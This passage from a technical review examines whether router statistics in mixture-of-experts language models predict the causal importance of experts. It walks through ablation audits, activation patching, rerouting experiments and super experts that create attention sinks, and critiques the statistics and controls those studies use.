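The model may still need an expert that has a head start, because training may have given important work to an expert that is always available. DeepSeekMoE's shared expert runs on every token by design, and disabling it greatly harmed the model's performance. To test the geometric explanation, researchers could subtract μ from the router's input while leaving the experts' own input unchanged. If the router then stopped selecting the expert and the loss stayed the same, the head start would explain why the expert had been selected so often. Replacing an expert's output with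 its average over many tokens would test whether the model needs only a fixed vector from it.

Any such test needs a comparison group from the same layer. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, experts 1 and 9 could serve as that group because they reached the top six in all nine domains but did not make the committee. If masking them did as much damage as masking two committee members, committee membership would add no information about causal importance beyond frequent selection. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a similar comparison for individual neurons within experts. Removing the neurons ranked highest for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to at most 0.4% in all six models tested, while removing the same number of low-ranked neurons had little effect.

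Groups of experts chosen by routing mass did less well in a controlled test. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. The researchers used routing mass to identify six groups of experts that seemed tied to particular languages or abilities, and registered their predictions before removing any experts. They compared removing each group with removing the same number of random experts. A group passed if removing it harmed its own language or ability at least three times as much as any other. Only the Arabic group passed reliably, including on a separate body of text, although three of the six would have passed under a looser criterion.

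## Removing one expert at one token

Engmann and colleagues removed a single expert at a single token, a finer test than removing a group of experts, and checked whether the expert's statistics predicted the damage. They did this in three models and concluded that none of the four statistics they examined predicts how much an expert matters. Their data give little reason to trust routing frequency as a guide to importance per use. The data are less conclusive about the size of an expert's output as a guide, and they do not cover total importance.

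### The comparison at each token

The three models are OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, an older Qwen model with 24 layers. Each Qwen layer has one shared expert and 60 routed experts, 4 of which run per token. Engmann and colleagues picked five layers in each model, from the first MoE layer to the last. They ran the models on Wikipedia text and computed four statistics for every routed expert:

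- utilization rate, which is its routing frequency
- mean routing weight, which is its average gate weight when the router selects it
- activation norm, which reflects how large its activations are
- activation standard deviation, which reflects how much its activations vary.

For each statistic and layer, they then repeated these steps at 200 token positions.

1. List the routed experts that are active at the token.
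2. Silence the one with the highest value of the statistic and record the change in loss.
3. Restore it, silence the one with the lowest value and record the change again.
4. Subtract the second change from the first.

Suppose the eight active experts at a token have routing frequencies from 5% to 30%. If silencing the 30% expert raises the loss by 0.03 nats and silencing the 5% expert raises it by 0.01, the difference is +0.02 nats. If frequently used experts matter more when they run, these differences should be positive on average. Each combination of statistic, layer and model gives a "cell" of 200 differences. With four statistics, five layers and three models, there are 60 cells.

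### Effect sizes and thresholds

Engmann and colleagues summarise each cell with a measure called Cohen's d:

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences.

If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that about 58% of them were positive, compared with 50% for a d of 0.

Two tests then check whether a cell's result could be noise. The paired t-test compares the average difference with the spread of the differences. With 200 positions, its test statistic is d × √200, or about 14d. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones, so a few extreme values have less influence. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

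With 20 cells per model, the usual cutoff of p = 0.05 would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time, assuming independent cells and no real effects. Engmann and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests, giving 0.0025. A cell needs a d of about 0.22 to pass. They also treated any cell where the two tests disagreed as noise.

The effect on the loss can be considerable even when d is small. Suppose that at one token in 20, removing the higher-ranked expert raises the loss by 2 nats more than removing the lower-ranked one, and that at all other tokens the two removals have the same effect. The average difference is then 0.1 nats, which is more than the average increase in loss from removing the top expert from OLMoE's last layer. But the differences vary so much across tokens that d is only 0.23.

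### Sixty cells and a control

None of the 60 cells passed. To check that the method could find an effect, Engmann and colleagues ran a control that ranked the active experts by their gate weights at the token being tested. An expert with an average gate weight of 0.05 may have a weight of 0.2 at one token, and only the control accounts for this. Because the control involved five tests per model instead of 20, its cutoff was 0.01.

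The table summarises the 15 effects for each statistic and for the control, calculated from the audit's detailed results.

| Ranking the active experts by | Positive effects | Average d | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization rate | 10 of 15 | 0.032 | −0.131 to 0.163 |
| Mean routing weight | 8 of 15 | 0.009 | −0.095 to 0.129 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 of 15 | 0.060 | −0.098 to 0.222 |
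| Activation norm | 14 of 15 | 0.065 | −0.095 to 0.157 |
| Gate weight at the token (control) | 13 of 15 | 0.079 | −0.114 to 0.231 |

The control passed the corrected t-test in one layer, OLMoE's last, where d was 0.231 and p was 0.0013. In OLMoE, d was −0.114 in the first layer and higher in the later layers. The other two models showed no such rise. Engmann and colleagues argue that the last-layer result rules out low statistical power as the reason the four statistics failed.

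This argument has a weakness, because the control's success is hardly stronger than one of the failures. In Qwen's last layer, activation standard deviation had a d of 0.222 and passed the corrected t-test with a p-value of 0.002. Engmann and colleagues rejected it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The control's Wilcoxon p-value in OLMoE's last layer was 0.019, which is also above its corrected cutoff of 0.01. If the Wilcoxon test has to meet the corrected cutoff, both results fail. If it only has to meet the ordinary cutoff of 0.05, both pass. (In a workshop abstract, Engmann and colleagues give 0.17 as the upper limit for all 60 cells, which is too low for the Qwen cell.)

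Treating disagreement between the tests as noise is also debatable. A few large differences can produce a significant t-test result but a weaker Wilcoxon result. Those differences could be flukes, or they could come from experts that matter a great deal at a few tokens.

Even if the control counts as a success, it shows only that the method can detect an effect of about 0.23. With 200 positions and a significance cutoff of 0.0025, the t-test would miss a true d of 0.1 about 95% of the time. The control averaged only 0.079 and failed in 14 of 15 layers.

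Of the 60 effects, 44 are positive, although Engmann and colleagues also argue that the signs are inconsistent across layers, as one would expect if there were no real effects. For activation norm and activation standard deviation, all 20 effects in Qwen and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are positive. Six effects would have passed the t-test at the usual cutoff of 0.05, and all six are positive. By chance, about three would pass, split between the two signs.

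If each sign were an independent coin flip, 14 or more positives out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. Ten or more, the result for utilization, would occur about once in seven. These odds are rough because the cells may not be independent. They all use the same body of text, and two statistics can pick out the same expert at the same token. Still, the consistent signs suggest that experts with larger activations matter slightly more when they run. The evidence that frequently used experts matter more is much weaker.

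Averaging also seems to remove most of the information in the gate weights. Ranking experts by gate weight at the token gave an average d of 0.079, while ranking them by mean gate weight gave 0.009. In OLMoE's last layer, the two values were 0.231 and −0.095, so an expert's mean weight may be a poor guide to its importance at a particular token even where its weight at that token is informative.

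Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide, about 0.14 on either side of each estimate. They claim only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect, not that the true effects are zero. This claim fairly describes the results but is weaker than their headline finding that no statistic "predicts causal expert importance".

### Removing up to seven of the eight active experts

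In a second experiment, Engmann and colleagues silenced several of OLMoE's active experts at once, starting with the one that had the largest gate weight. They did this at 500 token positions in each of six layers. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, for four of these layers.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
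| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In layers 0 to 9, removing one expert at one token raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average for seven of the eight experts. A rise of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 8%. In layer 15, the last layer, the rise was 0.431 nats, which lowers that probability by about 35%.

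Removing experts has little effect at most tokens but a large effect at some, which the averages don't show. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer. But at one position in 20, removing them from layer 15 raised the loss by at least 2.6 nats, which cuts the probability of the right token to about 7% of its previous value. In the earlier layers, this one-in-20 threshold was as high as 0.71 nats, enough to halve the probability.

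Engmann and colleagues conclude that early layers are so redundant that almost any way of choosing experts to remove looks harmless. This redundancy also limits what they can learn about those layers from their main test, because if removing seven experts barely changes the loss at a typical token, even a perfect ranking of the eight would produce only tiny differences. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an extreme case. GPT-2 small, an early language model, scored 0% on an arithmetic task, so removing a component could not lower the score, and an unchanged score was no evidence of what that component did.

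The redundancy may not lie within the layer, either. After seven removals, the only routed expert left is the one with the smallest gate weight, and its output is unchanged, so it can hardly be making up for the other seven. More likely, the layer's whole contribution at that token was small, or later layers don't need it. Removing all eight experts would help settle this, but the experiment stopped at seven.

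The choice of experts can matter across a whole model even when there is redundancy at one token in one layer. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model still ran eight experts but chose them at random. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error that grows exponentially with the loss, rose by 1,667%, which corresponds to a loss increase of about 2.9 nats per token. Keeping the router's choices but discarding its weights raised perplexity by only 50%, a loss increase of about 0.4 nats per token.

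### From gate weight to prediction

Engmann and colleagues also studied why the router's weights are so weakly related to the loss. They split the path from the router to the prediction into two links and measured each with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the experts identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

The first link is between an expert's gate weight and how far the layer's output moves when that expert is removed. Across Qwen's 60 routed experts, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.74 in all five layers. Some of this correlation is expected, because the distance equals the size of the lost contribution, gⱼ · ‖Eⱼ‖, which includes the gate weight as a factor.

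The second link is from that distance to the effect on the logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In Qwen, the correlation was only 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the other four. In OLMoE, it became stronger only in the last layer, the same layer where gate weight predicted the change in loss. Engmann and colleagues call their measure of the effect on the logits "relative compensation" but give no formula for it, so these correlations are hard to interpret precisely.

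The average distance grew about 41-fold from OLMoE's first layer to its last, from 0.0041 to 0.1697. It grew about as much in Qwen, where gate weight did not become a reliable predictor of the loss. Larger changes to the hidden state therefore cannot fully explain what happens in OLMoE's last layer. Engmann and colleagues do not attribute it to any particular feature of the model's design or training.

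An expert's average distance, taken over the tokens that use it, is exactly its REAP score, the average of gate weight times output size. The main test left out this score, and none of the four statistics in the audit combines the two factors. If relative compensation does measure importance, the results for Qwen suggest that REAP would modestly predict importance in the middle and late layers. A token-level test could check this by ranking the active experts once by REAP score and once by gⱼ · ‖Eⱼ‖ at the token itself.

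### Frequency among experts that are already running

At each token, Engmann and colleagues compared only experts that the router had already selected. They therefore tested whether frequently used experts are more important per use, which does not show which experts are more important in total.

Suppose silencing either of two experts harms the model's output by the same amount each time that expert would have run, but the router selects the first four times as often. The audit would show no difference between them, although removing the first from the whole model would do about four times as much harm as removing the second.

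The audit also measures the loss only at the token where the expert goes silent, and so misses any effect on later tokens.

Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not show that pruning by these statistics fails, because engineers who prune a model delete experts everywhere at once and often retrain it afterwards. They still conclude that such pruning succeeds because the early layers are redundant, not because the statistics identify dispensable experts. They pruned no models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

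The three models Engmann and colleagues studied each run between 6.7% and 12.5% of their routed experts per token. Mixtral-8x7B runs two of its eight experts, so it has fewer others to fall back on, and they leave open whether the statistics work better in models of that kind. They also point out that engineers could not use gate weights at individual tokens to choose which experts to delete, because those weights are known only once the model processes the token.

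### Other tests that silence one expert

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether an expert that the router often selects for a topic's words is especially important for that topic. For each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the expert that most often ranked first for a set of religious words. They then removed one such expert from one layer on prompts where the router had selected it, and compared the effect with removing a matched expert.

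On 64 prompts, removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the matched expert did, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.62 points to a rise of 0.04. The difference shrank to 0.09 points in a test on 42 prompts with a control expert matched on output size. A similar test with clock times also found no reliable effect, but the model gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%, which a moderate disturbance may barely change. Athmaram and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

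Silencing one expert can greatly change a prediction. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak took the expert with the largest gate weight for a given prompt and set its weights to zero, one layer at a time. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", silencing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the largest effect they found, so it is a poor guide to the typical expert. Testing whether the experts with the largest gate weights are unusually important would also require silencing experts with smaller weights on the same prompts, as Engmann and colleagues did in their control.

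### The comparison with attention weights and saliency maps

According to Engmann and colleagues, researchers have mistaken routing statistics for measures of causal importance, as they did earlier with attention weights and with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. The evidence on both earlier cases is more mixed than this comparison suggests.

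Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, deleted words one at a time from texts such as film reviews and measured how much a model's prediction changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights on the same words. In recurrent networks, an older type of language model, the average correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 depending on the data. Attention weights therefore weakly predicted the effect of deleting a word. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlations were higher by about 0.375 on average.

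Jain and Wallace also showed that a model could often reach almost the same prediction with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to this second argument. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand does not produce a plausible alternative explanation. They also found that giving every word equal weight barely lowered performance on some data sets. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They set such data aside because a model that does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains its decisions. OLMoE's early layers pose much the same problem for a test of expert importance.

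*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) is the study closest in design to the expert audit. Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the item with the highest attention weight from a text classifier's final attention layer with the effect of removing a random item. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output more, but often only slightly more, even when its weight was much larger. In one type of model, neither removal changed the classifier's decision for 84% to 90% of texts. For 8% to 12%, removing the top item changed the decision but removing the random item did not, and for 1% to 3% the reverse happened. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. The small but mostly positive effects of activation norm look similar.

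Saliency maps are a looser parallel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, so they could not explain what the model had learned. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, so those methods passed. The test only checks whether a map depends on the model, which is a weaker requirement than predicting what happens when someone removes part of the input.

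Even the failures may partly reflect the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that when an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained model and a random one may both highlight it. When they used images with several objects, only one of which mattered for the task, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the two models.

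Engmann and colleagues draw a general lesson from these cases about which evidence can support which claims. They build on *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers should match their claims to the rung of Pearl's hierarchy that their evidence reaches. A statistic computed from observed data may still predict the effect of an intervention well.

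How well attention weights predict the effect of changing a word can depend on how researchers compute a score from them. *RIFT* (2026) describes a score that uses a language model's attention weights to trace the strongest route from each word of a prompt to the answer. This score predicts the effect of replacing a word with a random one 77% to 96% as well as a second random replacement of the same word does. Attention flow, an older score based on the same kind of weights, was much less informative. In Qwen3 models, it ranked the words from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

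## Changing the routing or restoring an expert's output

Silencing can test only the experts that the router selects, so researchers have also shifted the router's scores, copied an expert's output from one run of a model into another, and sent tokens to experts that the router would not have selected. The choice of comparison matters in these experiments because almost any expert that runs will look important compared with one that does not.

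### Driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, look for "driver experts", whose routing scores strongly affect a model's predictions. They first run the model normally and record its probability distribution over outputs, P. They then perturb expert i's score by a fixed amount of 1, before the softmax, and record the new distribution, Qᵢ. The expert's causal effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

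effect of expert i = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Qᵢ(y)), summed over the possible outputs y.

The effect is 0 if nothing changes. If the perturbation turns a 60–40 split between two answers into an even one, it is 0.02.

For comparison, they identify "domain experts" by multiplying an expert's routing frequency on a subject by a measure of the router's certainty when it selects that expert. An expert can belong to both groups.

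Hu and colleagues tested both groups in Mixtral-8x7B, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE by multiplying the experts' router scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. The tasks were recognising emotions in television dialogue, school mathematics and MMLU. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task and model | Unchanged | Domain raised | Driver raised | Domain lowered | Driver lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
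| Emotions, Mixtral | 51.4 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Emotions, DeepSeek | 60.8 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 55.3 | 51.5 |
| Emotions, Qwen | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 54.2 | 50.3 |
| Mathematics, Mixtral | 80.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | 84.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 81.2 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| MMLU, Mixtral | 63.2 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 63.0 | 62.5 |
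| MMLU, DeepSeek | 47.6 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 60.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 59.1 |

Lowering the driver experts reduced mathematics scores by 5 to 9 points, while lowering the domain experts reduced them by 1 to 3. On MMLU, however, lowering the domain experts did more harm than lowering the driver experts in DeepSeek, and slightly more in Qwen.

Some of the figures are doubtful. Discussing Mixtral's results on emotions, Hu and colleagues give 43.1% for lowering the domain experts and 44.1% for lowering the driver experts, which would make the domain experts more important. Their results table has these two numbers the other way round. Either way, the difference is only about a point, so Mixtral's results offer little support for the distinction on this task. On mathematics, raising the two groups gave identical scores to four digits in every model, although lowering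 them did not. That would be a strange coincidence for two different groups of experts, and may be a copying error.

A more basic problem is that the driver measure depends on the routing. Write y for a layer's weighted sum of expert outputs, with gate weights that add up to 1. If a selected expert's score rises by a small amount ε, y changes by about

ε · gⱼ · (Eⱼ − y).

This change depends partly on the gate weight, as the pruning scores did. Raising an expert's routing score by 1 increases a gate weight of 0.5 to 0.73, but a weight of 0.05 only to 0.13. If the expert is far below the selection cutoff, its score can rise by 1 without changing the output at all. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the top-selected experts dominate the effect and that it is not a complete causal measure.

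They also report no comparison with random experts or with experts that the router uses equally often. Accuracy falls when the experts a model relies on get less weight, but it is still unclear whether the driver measure can pick out the most important of those experts.

### Restoring one expert's output in a damaged run

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, compared only experts that the router had selected. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from a normal run into a damaged one to see how much of the normal behaviour returns. One of their prompts is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the right continuation is "Virginia" and the wrong alternative is "Milan". The procedure has four steps.

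1. Run the prompt normally and record how far the logit of the right word exceeds that of the wrong one.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the model's representation of the subject, here the name of the road. The margin shrinks.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one MoE layer's output at the last token with its output from the normal run. The part of the margin that returns is the layer's "rescue".
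4. Do the same for a single expert, by adding the difference between its weighted output in the normal run and in the noisy one.

They did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, with 256 facts per model. They used half the facts to choose a layer and an expert, and the other half to test the choice.

The expert chosen in Qwen3 was expert 69 in layer 44. Restoring the whole layer recovered 0.901 logits on the test facts, and restoring this expert alone recovered 0.463, or 51.4% of the layer's effect. It recovered 0.400 logits more than other experts the router selected in the same layer for the same prompt.

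Using other selected experts as controls separates an expert's importance from its selection. An expert drawn at random from the layer's 128 would usually have been idle in both runs, with no output to restore, so expert 69 could outperform it simply because the router had selected expert 69. The router also selected the other active experts on the same prompt, so selection cannot explain why expert 69 outperforms them.

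To control for gate weight, Lu and colleagues then compared expert 69 with the active expert whose gate weight was closest to its own. Expert 69's advantage was 0.459, and it fell to 0.188 when they also scaled the two restored differences to the same length. The direction of the expert's output therefore matters as well as its size. The output also has to be for the right fact, since restoring expert 69's difference from another fact changed the margin by −0.032.

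Frequency still influenced which experts the study could find. A candidate had to be active for at least 64 of the 128 facts used for selection, and expert 69 was active for 112. An expert that was decisive for five of those facts and inactive for the rest could not have qualified. The results therefore show that a frequently used expert can be unusually important, but not how often rarely used experts are.

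Mixtral is the opposite case. The procedure picked expert 6 in layer 19, which was active for 91 of the 128 selection facts (71%, compared with 25% under even routing). On the test facts, it recovered only 0.099 of the layer's 0.457 logits, 0.175 less than the other active expert. Part of this shortfall comes from facts for which the router did not select expert 6. On the 83 facts for which it did, the shortfall was 0.081. In that layer, being selected most of the time did not make the expert more important when it ran.

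Restoring both of the experts that Mixtral had selected in the normal run recovered essentially the layer's whole effect. This was expected, because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. Lu and colleagues therefore tested whether this pair was special. In 70 cases, the noise had caused at least one new expert to be selected, so they could compare the original pair with other pairs of experts active in either run. The original pair recovered 0.176 more than the average of those alternatives. The effect in Mixtral seems to come from the pair together, with no single expert standing out.

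The patches act only at the last token, and they keep the observed routing and gate weights within the patched layer. They show that an expert's normal output can partly repair a damaged prediction, but not that an undamaged model needs that output. Restoring expert 69 raised the correct word's probability for about two thirds of the facts, but never made that word the model's first choice.

### Routes the model did not take

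While Lu and colleagues compared experts that ran, Yoon and colleagues asked whether other experts should have run instead. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B's own solutions to hard mathematics problems, which they had verified as correct. At each token, they compared the eight experts chosen by the final layer's router with 32 alternative sets of eight. To build the alternatives, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 experts the router scored highest and took the top eight again, so every route needed the same amount of computation. They judged each route by the probability the model assigned to the next token of the correct solution when using that route.

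They grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes: above 90% ("confident"), from 50% to 90% ("ambiguous"), and 50% or below ("fragile").

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Router's route was the best of 33 | Probability, router's route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
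| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

If the 33 routes were interchangeable, the router's route would rank first about 3% of the time. On fragile tokens, it ranked first less often than that, but it was in the top ten for 36.7% of them, compared with 30% by chance. The router seems to choose a middling route for these tokens.

No real router could close the whole 20-point gap on fragile tokens. Yoon and colleagues pick the best route after seeing the right token, and the best of 33 tries will look good even if the routes differ only by luck. They acknowledge that the gap may also be inflated where the model sampled the correct token by luck.

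Nearly four fifths of the final layer's selections in these solutions fall on confident tokens, where even the best alternative would have added only 0.2 percentage points to the probability. Routing frequency counts these selections the same as those on fragile tokens, where the choice can change the probability by 20 points. But Yoon and colleagues compare whole sets of eight experts, so their results do not show which individual experts were wrongly chosen or left out.

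The pattern was similar in other layers and models. The gap on fragile tokens was 11.4 points in Qwen3's first layer and 12.8 in a middle one. In the final layer, it was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 20.8 for OLMoE. OLMoE's router chose the best route on 6.4% of fragile tokens, somewhat more often than the other routers did.

Results for earlier layers are harder to interpret than those for the final layer because changing the routing there can also change which experts later layers use. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced selected experts with unselected ones in two or three layers at once. This changed the expert selection in at least one later layer in 91.5% of cases in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma 4. When they forced the later layers to keep their original experts, the average effect on the answer was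 91% as large in Qwen3.6 and 93% as large in Gemma 4. Later rerouting therefore changed the average effect only modestly, but it was a major source of error in predicting the effects of particular swaps from gradients.

Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which is computed only from the route taken. They derive this from much the same formula that limits the driver measure. The gradient of the loss with respect to an expert's score is proportional to gⱼ and to how much adding Eⱼ − y to the output would raise or lower the loss, so it is zero for an unselected expert.

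To test whether a model could route tokens better among its existing experts, they retrained only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. At tokens with a loss above 0.1 nats, they sampled alternative routes. When a sampled route had a lower loss, they raised the router's scores for experts used only in that route and lowered its scores for experts used only in the current one. They trained on about 2,200 solutions for each of two models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b, then tested both on recent competition problems. The chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts rose slightly for most values of K.

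The mechanism behind the gain is less clear. On solutions written by the original Qwen3, the new router chose the best route on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%, but the average probability of the right token in that group fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. The fall may not be real, because the alternatives come from the router itself and the group therefore changed with the update. Still, the better ranking brought no obvious gain in probability. Yoon and colleagues present the update as a check that some better routes are within reach, and the results support only that conclusion.

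Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, used importance per use to change the routing directly. For each expert, they removed it at difficult tokens where the router had selected it and averaged the rise in loss. Many experts with a large average effect had low routing probabilities. The researchers rescaled the effects to run from 0 to 1 within each layer, and then chose experts by

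routing probability + 0.1 × rescaled effect.

With 128 experts in a layer, uniform routing would give each expert a probability of about 0.008, so a bonus of up to 0.1 can easily determine which experts run. They also moved some computation to layers that seemed to matter more for difficult tokens, while keeping the total number of active experts about the same.

The average score on tests of factual accuracy rose from 48.0 to 50.0 in Qwen3, from 38.1 to 43.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 33.6 to 35.5 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3, the bonus alone gave a score of 49.3. The measured effects therefore seem to contain useful information that the router does not use. But the main control, which chose experts at random and scored 44.0 in Qwen3, was too weak to prove this. A stricter control would shuffle the bonuses among the experts in each layer, to test whether the gain depends on which expert gets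 which bonus. Most of DeepSeek's gain also came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and its score on school mathematics fell from 20.0 to 17.5.

### Forcing the router toward particular experts

Athmaram and colleagues could not show that Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on any single religion expert, but forcing the model to use these experts had a clearer effect on its output. They used Chinese religious words to identify one religion expert per layer, then added 8 to those experts' router scores in 16 middle layers while the model processed neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as when they promoted random experts instead.

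They also made the comparison most relevant to routing frequency by promoting other experts that the router used as often as the religion experts. Religious words were then much less likely than when they promoted the religion experts. The religion experts' effect was 3.7 times as large, and 7.4 times as large on a second list of words that had played no part in the design. Experts with equal routing frequency can therefore affect a model's predictions quite differently.

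However, the intervention gave the promoted expert a gate weight of about 0.96, more than twice the 0.42 or so that a top-ranked expert normally gets. With the weight set to 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Even with full steering, the total probability of the religious words was only 0.8%, and the model's text hardly changed. The result also varied between models, from 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE to 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

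Differences in routing frequency can still help researchers choose which experts to change. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, labelled each step of a model's reasoning as planning, checking earlier work or one of four other behaviours. They then ranked experts by

selection rate during the behaviour − selection rate overall.

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng score an expert by how much more often it runs during a behaviour, such as planning, than it does overall. An expert that runs on 22% of planning tokens and 2% of all tokens scores 0.20, while one that runs on 30% of both scores 0. They forced the router to select or exclude high-scoring experts, which shortened the answers of four models on four benchmarks by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. The same edits to equally large random sets of experts made answers longer in 14 of 16 cases. This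 comparison somewhat favours the chosen experts, because the researchers picked the best configuration for each benchmark on separate development questions and did not require the random sets to match the chosen ones in overall frequency. They add that an expert's association with a behaviour does not alone show what the expert controls.

Forcing the router to select an expert is generally a bigger change than blocking one. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that activation takes up one of the few places in the top k, while suppression removes one option among many. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* tested both interventions in very small models, with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 simple experts per layer. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7%, and blocking a geographic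 expert lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking an expert for number words had no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. Steering the router toward number experts raised the probability of number words by 63%, but this kind of steering shifts the scores of all the experts in a layer, so the increase may not come from the targeted experts alone.

Blocking random experts in the same models also had no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak treat this as evidence that the time and geographic experts are special, but the router would rarely have selected a random expert on those prompts.

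## Small sets of experts whose removal breaks the model

Removing one expert usually changes a model's predictions only a little, but removing a few particular experts breaks some models. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model then repeated itself until it reached its length limit. They call these experts "super experts" and define them by the size of their outputs, a definition that does not specify how often the router selects them.

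### How the first token becomes an attention sink

Super experts matter because of how they affect attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and at every token each head assigns attention weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. In that case, heads in trained models tend to put the weight on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

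In Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose layers are numbered from 0, the sink forms as follows.

1. The router gives the first token exceptionally high scores for one expert in each of three early layers: experts 68, 92 and 82 in layers 1, 2 and 3. Its scores for other tokens are much more even.
2. Each of these experts adds an extreme value to the first token's hidden state. Of the 2,048 entries in the hidden state, all three experts mainly change the same one, entry 940.
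3. Later layers add their updates to the hidden state without erasing this value, so it persists through nearly all of them. Researchers call it a massive activation.
4. Before each attention layer, the model normalises the hidden state, which shrinks the first token's other entries to almost nothing.
5. Heads in later layers then give the first token most of their attention but take very little information from it.

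The normalisation in step 4 divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole hidden state,

RMS(h) = √(Σ hᵢ² / 2,048).

If every entry is about 1, the root mean square is about 1, and dividing by it changes almost nothing. If one entry is 1,000 and the rest are still 1, the root mean square is about 22, and the other entries shrink to about 0.045. A head therefore copies very little information from the first token. It still gives that token a lot of weight because the weight also depends on direction, and the first token's vector points in nearly the direction that scores highly with the later tokens' queries.

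Su and colleagues tested parts of this chain by removing the experts. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations, and the first token lost roughly 90% of the attention it had received. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) deleted only the extreme entry from expert 68's output, and only at the first three tokens. The sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 onward, while a random change of the same size had much less effect. In all 232 prompts they checked in Qwen3's chat format, the extreme value appeared at the second token, which marks whose turn it is.

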